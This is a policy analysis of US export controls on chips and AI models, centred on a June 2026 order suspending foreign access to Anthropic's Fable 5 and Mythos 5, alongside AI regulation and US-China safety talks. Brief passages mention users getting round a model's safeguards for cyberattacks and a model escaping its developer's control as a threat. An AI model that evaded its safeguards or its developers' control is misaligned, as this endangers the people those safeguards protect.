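| South Korea | −1.8 |
| Germany | −2.4 |
| Canada | −7.1 |
| India | −16.9 |

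The American figure peaked at 324.6 in 2022, so it has fallen by

1 − (26.0 ÷ 324.6) ≈ 92 per cent

The United States still gained more people than any other country in the data. It also has by far the largest existing group, about 220,500 authors and inventors. If the figures are monthly, the net gain in 2025 was

26 × 12 = 312 people a year

or about 0.14 per cent of that group. American laboratories are not emptying, but they can no longer count on large net arrivals from abroad to help them grow.

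Visa policy is only one possible cause. The peak came more than two years before Trump returned to office, and most of his H-1B changes came too late to affect the 2025 figures much. The data come from people's published papers, datasets and models, so someone who moved recently may not yet appear in the right country.

The allies' recruitment drives showed little sign of having worked in the figures up to 2025. Canada was losing people, and France was barely gaining any. Most of the new money had not reached researchers by then, so later figures will be a better test.

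The data leave out talent in China, so they cannot be used to measure how many researchers China is gaining from the United States. That number matters more to the competition between the two countries than the total number of arrivals. Student numbers offer some indirect evidence. The number of Chinese nationals studying in the United States fell by a quarter, from over 370,000 before the pandemic to about 277,000 in 2023–24, and India has since overtaken China as the largest source of foreign students.

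### Espionage and lost talent

Rubio, then a senator, argued in 2024 that a Chinese spy could enter the United States by enrolling as a graduate student or taking a job at a technology company. The risk is real, and in January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI systems for the benefit of China. But revoking student visas would not have stopped him, because he was already working at Google when he took the files.

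A broad ban would also keep out many people who would have strengthened American research. According to official survey data cited by The Wire China, 83 per cent of Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in science and engineering on temporary visas between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. At that rate, a ban would exclude nearly five students who would have stayed for every one who would have taken their training elsewhere.

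The ban would make sense only if the harm from the few who steal secrets, plus China's gain from those who return, exceeded the value of the work of the 83. One theft of a frontier model's weights might be that harmful. But most students never have access to such secrets, and a laboratory can protect its secrets by restricting who can use its systems. Some excluded students would also finish their training in China and join laboratories there, which the ban is meant to prevent.

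The 83 per cent figure is limited because it covers all of science and engineering, and these graduates made most of their decisions before the threats of 2025. Someone who stays in the United States can still pass on secrets. Even so, the evidence favours checking people who will work with sensitive technology over excluding students by nationality.

### Deemed exports

The deemed export rule in American export law covers the release of controlled technology and source code to foreign nationals in the United States. A release can be a conversation, a document or an inspection that reveals how a machine works. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents or people with refugee protection.

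Suppose a Californian company wants to teach a controlled chipmaking process to two engineers who are Chinese citizens. If exporting the process to China requires a licence, the company will generally need one to teach an engineer on an H-1B visa, but not one with a green card. The company must state in the H-1B petition whether it needs this licence. BIS can therefore limit what the engineer on the visa sees at work even after the immigration authorities have admitted him or her.

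The rule exempts published information and basic research that scientists are free to publish, so it does not cover most university work on AI, even if the results help Chinese developers. It applies only to technology on the control lists, so an engineer's general skill at training models is not covered. If the engineer later takes controlled knowledge home to China, that is an ordinary export and may need its own licence, though this requirement is hard to enforce.

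A deemed export licence works best when an employer can separate the few people who need controlled information from everyone else, which is much harder for an AI model with millions of users. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

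## The June 2026 order on foreign access to Anthropic's models

The United States first enforced export controls on the use of an AI model in June 2026, through a Commerce Department letter to Anthropic. The licence requirement lasted 18 days and applied to citizens of both allied and rival countries.

### From the letter to the return of service

Anthropic, a developer in San Francisco, released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work, under Project Glasswing.

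On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which took effect immediately. Its main demand was that the company obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

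Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, while its other models stayed available. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company did this because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

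US officials believed users could get round Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks, while Anthropic said the reported method was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get from other public models. The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that the company refused. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence.

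Lutnick loosened the order on 26 June and withdrew it on 30 June:

| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Approved organisations and their foreign employees | No customers |
| 1 July | Approved organisations, with more under discussion | The public |

The 26 June letter also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos again but left the restrictions on Fable in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Mythos probably came back first, despite its weaker safeguards, because officials could approve its few users by name. All of those users were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). After the licence requirement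 ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on which foreign partners could have Mythos, so Washington kept some influence over access without a formal control.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

When someone in Paris sends a prompt to a model in an American data centre, the model runs there and the user receives only the reply, not the weights or source code. The question under export law is whether Anthropic has nevertheless released controlled technology to a foreigner.

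BIS had previously held that remote use was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated software used over the internet as a service if no technology or source code changed hands. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS added in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The House of Representatives seems to have shared BIS's view, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, the still-pending bill to give BIS authority over remote use.

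Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither establishes that using a model remotely is an export. The second is also an odd basis for restricting civilians from countries such as Canada, and Mayer Brown calls its worldwide use unprecedented.

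Rozenshtein identifies three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees and not its ordinary users.
- **Dangerous answers.** Controlled technology includes information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Some of a model's answers might qualify. To justify banning all foreign use on this ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.
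- **Any use of the model.** This is the broadest reading and the hardest to square with BIS's earlier opinions.

He considered the legal basis plausible, but he was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter's text made the second reading less likely, because Lutnick had restricted the models themselves and had not mentioned particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone make.

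The government's best argument for the third reading may be distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a developer can reproduce much of a model's ability this way, giving access to the model might amount to releasing the technology.

The Harvard Law Review essay replies with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that it can run. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule covers only source code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release of technology, the possibility of distillation should not make sharing a model's answers one. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier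 than reconstructing source code, but greater ease is a reason for Congress to change the rule, not for BIS to assume that Congress already has.

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, starts from the broader principle that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and argues that a frontier model is just the kind of capability they exist to govern. The argument supports controlling the transfer of a model, but it does not show that a model is transferred when it answers a question.

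The letter was also unusual in applying to foreigners inside the United States. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed export rule because it worried about the effect on American business. Lutnick made no such exemption until 26 June, so for two weeks the order denied access to some of the engineers who might have fixed the problem.

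Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to computing power depends less on the disputed theory, because it mainly restricts the supply of chips, which BIS clearly has authority to control.

### What allied governments said and did

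Group of Seven (G7) leaders met in Evian, France, within days of the order. President Emmanuel Macron told them it was a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI but that the limits were a "bad thing", Grenada Chronicle reports. He called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist".

The European Union had a particular grievance because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and the order took that away within days. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, also spoke of a wake-up call. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that it would be wrong simply to accept what had happened and that Canada should diversify, according to Thorbecke, in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI*. A few politicians were less troubled, including Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament,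 who thought Europe was "better off without these models" because of the security risks (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

Governments first tried to regain access. Macron talked with G7 leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about using "trusted partners" to deploy advanced models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Lutnick made a similar offer at the summit. Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, warns that allies would then have to compete for places on a list that Washington could change at will.

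Europe also put money into its own models. On 19 June the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build a model in 24 languages, with a dedicated cluster of 6,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to FoxxeLabs' *Europe's EUROPA Consortium Wins €300M Frontier AI Challenge with Multilingual Foundation Model*. The competition must have started before the order, so the order can't have caused it. At 36,000 to 56,000 TPP a chip, the cluster comes to between

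6,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 14,000

and

6,000 × 56,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 21,000

H100-equivalents. That is less than 2 per cent of SpaceX's Colossus 2, by Epoch AI's figures, and the chips are American.

Britain kept working closely with Washington. Its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release, and in July the institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of a Chinese model. One of the quickest responses in Asia came from the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised a model as free from "the risk of export controls" (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*). Governments still joined American projects after the order, and in November Britain, Japan and several others signed the San Francisco Declaration.

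### A lever with no demand attached

Washington asked no foreign government for anything in return for lifting the order. Seth (2026) reports in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, defended the restrictions as a way to keep infrastructure safe. Shamir thinks officials may have wanted to take Fable away from everyone, including Americans, and used export controls to do it.

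Anthropic made the concessions, promising the government expanded early access to its most capable new models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and the president had already asked developers, in an order of 2 June, to submit models voluntarily for testing before release. Still, the letter gave the government much more bargaining power over an American company than over any state.

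Allies learned that they could lose access without having done anything to provoke it. In the bargaining model described earlier, this raises q, the chance that a country suffers the harm even after it concedes. If Washington later offers model access in return for a concession such as stricter export controls, an ally will have reason to ask how long the access would last. Lutnick's offer to trusted partners was an inducement, but he made it while the sudden cut-off was still in force.

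The timing also made the order a poor demonstration of power. Losing the models did Europe little immediate harm, because OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 remained available and European public services had not yet built much around American models. A government that wanted leverage would have waited until customers depended on the technology. By acting early, Washington warned them while they could still diversify easily. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that US leverage will last only while American models are far enough ahead to make access valuable.

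Shamir suggests that Europe could gain leverage by hosting more data centres, since American developers are short of computing power. In May Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in a competitor's cluster. Hosting would give the developer more to lose from a cut-off, and so perhaps make one less likely, but the US government would still have authority over an American company's servers in Europe.

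### The comparison with GPS and Galileo

Europe faced a similar problem with satellite navigation. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) and deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. European governments worried about relying on a system that another country could degrade or switch off. They approved their own system, Galileo, in 2002, and it began offering services in December 2016.

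Europe went ahead with Galileo even though the United States had stopped degrading the GPS signal, which suggests that allies may keep building an alternative after Washington lifts a restriction. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) draws a similar lesson from Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary at the time, recalls that distrust persisted despite reforms and that the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States.

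Building a European frontier model would be harder than building Galileo in one important way. A navigation system that gave accurate positions in 2016 is still useful today, whereas a model can fall behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. After three years, a programme that had budgeted to match today's best model would face a bill between

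2³ = 8 and 3.5³ ≈ 43

times as large. Europe could also build and launch its own satellites, but a European model would still need chips from an American designer, at least for now.

In other ways AI users are better off than GPS users were. They can already switch between several developers, and many tasks don't need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller states aim to control how they run and deploy models, negotiate guarantees of access, and pool resources with their neighbours, instead of trying to match the leaders in training. Companies may resist even a modest policy of buying European. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that businesses are warning that isolation is inefficient.

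### Do such orders help Chinese open-weight models?

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE) says in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that users will now expect Washington to treat future OpenAI and Google models as possible security risks too, and might therefore lose access to them. Customers who want a fallback will look at open-weight models, and the most capable of these are Chinese, according to Fortune (2026). Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, and neither its developer nor a government can switch off a copy that a customer runs on its own computers.

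Chinese companies saw the opportunity immediately. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order. According to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, the model scored within a percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one important benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin".

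The evidence supports that cautious version of the argument better than a stronger one, because many customers were already turning to Chinese models when the order gave them another reason to do so. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, which connects developers to many different models, and that in 2026 they accounted for about 61 per cent of usage among its top models. They published this less than three weeks after the order, so most of the increase must have come earlier, and low prices are a likelier cause. They also mention that Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think build on Alibaba's Qwen, but such projects take longer than three weeks, so both must have begun before the order.

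OpenRouter also represents only part of the market. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic together. This suggests that most paying customers have stayed with American models, although revenue figures don't include people who run free models themselves. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment calls Chinese models "an attractive back-up" for some applications in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), and adds that no other country is close to the United States in data centres or chip production.

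Open-weight models are a weaker substitute for Mythos than for Fable. In July the British and American AI institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on a 32-step task in a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would see a different gap. Even so, a security agency that had to replace Mythos with an open-weight model would probably notice the difference, while a company that used Fable to draft reports might not.

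Beijing could also limit this hedge. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that since June Chinese officials have been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models, and their October draft would require licences to export the weights of some large models. A government that relies on GLM-5.2 therefore cannot be sure of getting the next version.

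## How these levers differ from AI regulation

Export controls restrict who may obtain a chip or a model, while AI regulation sets rules for how companies must build, test and use AI systems, whoever their customers are. Governments sometimes use one for the other's purpose, as when the Commerce Department responded to a safety concern about Anthropic's models with an export order.

### What AI laws require

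The broadest AI law in force is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's guide, *AI Act*, explains that the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and building facial recognition databases by scraping the internet. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or score exams, must meet detailed requirements. Most other systems face few duties or none.

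The act also covers general-purpose models. Developers of models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The largest Chinese model, at about 2 × 10^25, would exceed this threshold, which is a tenth of the one in China's draft export catalogue. The act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based.

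In June 2026 the EU postponed much of this. Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026) reports that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into products until 2 August 2028. The earlier deadlines were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* notes that the extensions do not change the risk levels. The amendment also added the ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of children or of people without their consent.

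The United States has no comparable federal law. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Some states have gone further. Tam reports in *United States* that since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

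Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals for federal rules. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in how much they would require:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
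| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended harm to third parties |

None of these bills would override stronger state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting requirements. Its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the revision. The SAFE AI draft has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Trump could veto any of these bills.

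### How the two kinds of rule compare

| | Export controls, tariffs and visa limits | AI laws and bills |
|---|---|---|
| What they control | Goods, technology and people crossing borders | The design, testing and use of AI systems |
| Who must comply | Exporters, importers, travellers, and some foreign buyers and data centres | Developers, and often the organisations that use their systems |
| Whom they mainly protect | The state and its industries | People whom an AI system might harm |
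| Public consultation | Often none before an export control or visa limit takes effect; Section 301 tariffs usually involve comments and hearings | Legislative debate, and usually consultation on detailed rules |
| Court review | Narrow for export controls, visa refusals and Section 232 tariffs | Usually broader, depending on the law |
| How fast they can change | Days or weeks, often by executive decision | Usually months or years, often by a vote of the legislature |

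Export controls and AI regulation leave different dangers unaddressed. Chip controls may slow a foreign army's AI programme, but they don't protect an American rejected by a faulty hiring system. Job applicants in Europe have protection under the EU AI Act, which exempts systems built only for military use. The US gave such systems as its official reason for the chip controls.

Export controls can also change much faster than AI regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, ten days after Bessent's televised complaint about Megaspeed. The EU took 222 days to amend the AI Act, from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to final approval on 29 June 2026, even though lawmakers had fast-tracked the amendment. Most of the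 SAFE AI draft would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

Emergency powers would narrow this difference. Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Secretary could order a company to halt a dangerous model almost immediately. Ted Lieu, an incoming House Democratic leader, wants to give the Homeland Security Department a similar power through his AI Kill Switch Act, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Either department could then act as quickly as BIS did in June 2026, but under a law Congress wrote for the purpose.

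Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress under which only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model would have to threaten, in the near future, either damage above $1 billion or death or serious injury to over 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold because it lost two models to a letter that came with no hearing. But a government that waited for proof of a billion-dollar risk might act too late.

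### Why a rule cannot serve both purposes well

A safety standard works only if companies expect it to last. The bargaining model described earlier applies to a company as well as to a state. Let h be the penalty for ignoring a rule and c the cost of complying. Then p is the chance of a penalty if the company ignores the rule, and q is the chance of one even if it complies. Suppose h is 10, c is 5, p is 0.9 and q is 0.05. The company complies, because

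(0.9 − 0.05) × 10 = 8.5

which is more than 5. Now suppose there is an even chance that the government will trade the rule away before it punishes anyone. That halves both p and q, so

(0.45 − 0.025) × 10 = 4.25

and the company does better to wait. It may never hire the safety engineers or build the tests that the rule was meant to bring about.

Trading away a safety rule also leaves the danger in place. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after the deal is signed. A government that can exchange its rules for concessions has a reason to write rules it doesn't need. Washington and Beijing have both introduced controls shortly before or during negotiations and then suspended them in return for something. If a regulator did this, companies would soon treat every new rule as negotiable.

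The permanence that makes a good standard makes a poor threat. If the United States keeps a rule whatever China does, p and q are equal, so

(p − q) × h = 0

and China has no reason to concede anything, however much the rule hurts. Some members of Congress want exactly this for chips. According to Lau and colleagues, the latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would bar China for good from buying top-end chips or using them remotely, and its supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill. It would make denial more dependable by taking the chips off the president's bargaining table.

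Governments can still bargain over safety if each side offers a safety rule in exchange for the other's. If two countries both agree to test models before release, each may become safer, as can happen with arms control. Problems arise when a government trades safety for something unrelated, such as farm purchases or a lower tariff.

### Licences that regulate abroad

A government can use export licences to regulate some of what companies do in other countries. BIS makes Chinese buyers of H200 chips screen their customers, and the Gulf companies that receive American chips have accepted security and reporting duties. Under the November 2026 rule, an American agency requires chip suppliers to ask who owns a data centre's customers, so a data centre in Malaysia may have to find out without any vote in the Malaysian parliament.

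The EU spreads its rules by making them a condition of access to its market. A Californian developer follows the AI Act because it wants European customers, much as a Malaysian data centre follows BIS rules because it wants Nvidia's chips. But BIS's published licence conditions deal mainly with theft, diversion and forbidden users, and do little to establish whether a model trained on the chips is safe. A developer in Abu Dhabi could meet every condition on who uses its computing power and still release a dangerous model.

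Trade deals have also brought American export policy into European computing centres. In a joint statement of 21 August 2025, as part of a deal that was mostly about tariffs, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also said it intended to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

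### Pressure on foreign digital laws

Washington has used the same levers against other countries' technology laws. On 28 May 2025, the same day he threatened Chinese students' visas, Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials he considered "complicit in censoring Americans". Semafor's *US will restrict visas for Chinese students and foreign regulators* (2025) reports that he singled out foreign regulatory action against American technology companies.

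Trump went further on 25 August 2025, threatening additional tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, legislation or regulations he considered discriminatory. He said he would also restrict exports of American technology and chips to them. Four days earlier, the EU had promised in the joint statement to buy American chips.

By the reasoning described earlier, AI chips make a better bargaining tool against Europe than against China, because the United States is willing to let Europeans have them. But the demand was too broad to work well, because a government could not tell whether it had to drop one tax, its competition rules or most of its digital law. The threat was also less believable because carrying it out would have hurt Nvidia. When BIS put new licence requirements on partner countries in 2026, its stated reasons were diversion and weak enforcement, not digital laws.

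Several governments gave way on taxes and fees but kept most of their digital rules:

| Government | What it changed or promised | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Withdrew its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks | Its other laws on online news and streaming |
| European Union | Confirmed in August 2025 that it would not charge network usage fees | Its laws on online content and digital competition |
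| South Korea | Promised in November 2025 that its platform and network-fee rules would not discriminate against American companies | The right to regulate platforms |
| Britain | Agreed to negotiate on digital trade | Its digital services tax, in its May 2025 trade deal |

Canada is the clearest case of coercion, because Trump made a specific demand and talks resumed once Canada met it. The European Commission responded to the August threat by insisting on its right to regulate economic activity in its territory. In December 2025 it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the EU's online content law. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed that law, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States. The Commission condemned the visa bans and left the law in place.

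It is harder to say whether American pressure also weakened the AI Act. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites media reports that large American and European companies lobbied for easier rules and that Washington raised concerns. Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, denied that the EU was "backing down" and said that companies needed technical standards before they could comply. The standards were late, and European companies had their own reasons for wanting a delay, so the EU might have delayed the rules without any threat from Washington.

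The amendment also gave American companies less than they might have wanted. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because they mostly gave the EU more time. Critics of American pressure could take some comfort that the EU postponed the Act's most burdensome obligations but repealed very few of them, and that it added a new ban.

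### The US-China talks on AI safety

The United States and China have started to discuss the dangers of AI while restricting each other's access to it. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel to communicate about incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence".

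Economic officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats at meetings in New York before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. But the White House gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not define which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other, as the Greek publication InfoCom points out. If an AI agent built on an American model broke into a Chinese company's network, for example, the United States might consider it a private matter for the developer while China considered it an attack.

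Bessent was slightly more specific in a speech on 10 November, saying the two sides expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Both countries could gain from this, since sharing a test for dangerous behaviour does not make a rival's models more capable. But some tests reveal what a model can do in a cyberattack, so each side will probably hold back the most useful ones.

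Bessent said Trump and Xi also agreed at their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control.

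VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. The agreement is therefore weaker in form than the one Xi reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, when both governments stated publicly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement as Bessent described it covers far more kinds of operation, but each army can decide which ones count as "major". A commander who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a machine's advice would formally comply.

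The two countries also disagree about international rules. In 2025 Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted regulation, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He may have meant that each country should write its own rules, in which case the dialogue would be for comparing them.

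Bessent leads both the trade negotiations and the AI dialogue, and his department directed the chip rule that BIS issued three days before Shenzhen. This gives him the authority to make a deal, but it also makes it easier for either side to suspend the safety talks in protest over trade. China halted nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, but so far it has not done the same with the AI talks. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety two days after Beijing threatened countermeasures over the November rule.

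### Tying chip access to safety

Some researchers want to use chip controls to support safety rules directly. In *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 Lawfare article, Cullen O'Keefe proposed a coalition whose member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and use controls on chips and computing power to stop outsiders from undercutting them. His model was President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which offered civilian nuclear technology under safeguards against its military use.

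Chips suit this purpose because frontier training needs so many of them and so few companies make them. A training run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in China's draft, shows the scale. An H100 can do 989 trillion calculations a second, and a developer might use 40 per cent of that in practice (an assumption). One chip would therefore need

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 seconds

or about 2.9 million days. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need

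2,900,000 ÷ 90 ≈ 32,000 chips

A site of that size is hard to hide from inspectors because it needs a large building and a lot of electricity. A developer could spread the work over several sites or take longer, but it would still need the chips.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how inspectors could use chips to verify training runs. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the weights of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and an inspector could later check that the recorded run would produce those weights. Governments would also track who owned the chips, so that nobody could assemble a large secret stock. Governments could then check compliance with a treaty that limited the size of training runs, or required certain tests above a threshold, instead of relying on trust.

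Some measures meant to catch chip smugglers would also provide location information that a treaty would need. The Chip Security Act, another bill that members of Congress want to attach to the defence bill, is meant to make exported chips report their location. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues.

Smuggling is also a reason to doubt that tracking would work. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about twenty times what the training run above would need. Shavit's safeguards would also be hard to add to chips already in use. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer calculations, so a treaty would have to lower its threshold over time, and each reduction would bring in more data centres to inspect.

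The political objection is more serious. Washington says it restricts chips partly to slow China's AI development, so Beijing has reason to see a safety condition on chips as another attempt to contain it. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20 in 2025 after an American official suggested location tracking. A device that lets a chip send data to its maker might also let someone switch the chip off. China would be accepting American supervision of its best computers without being able to inspect the chips on which American companies trained larger models.

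A reciprocal treaty could address part of this objection. Chinese inspectors, or an international agency, would have the same access in Texas as American inspectors in Inner Mongolia, and both countries would have to agree on the inspection hardware. But American developers would resist, and inspections might expose the secrets that export controls are supposed to protect. Bessent also describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds this view is unlikely to offer China equal access to chips in return for safety promises.

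Safety conditions would be easier to apply to partners such as the Gulf states, which want American chips and already accept conditions on their use. Washington could require large data centres to test the models trained there and report serious incidents. This requirement would be easier to defend if Washington imposed it on its own developers too, which no federal law currently does. Partners would also want to know that meeting the standard guaranteed them the chips, even during a dispute over tariffs or digital taxes.
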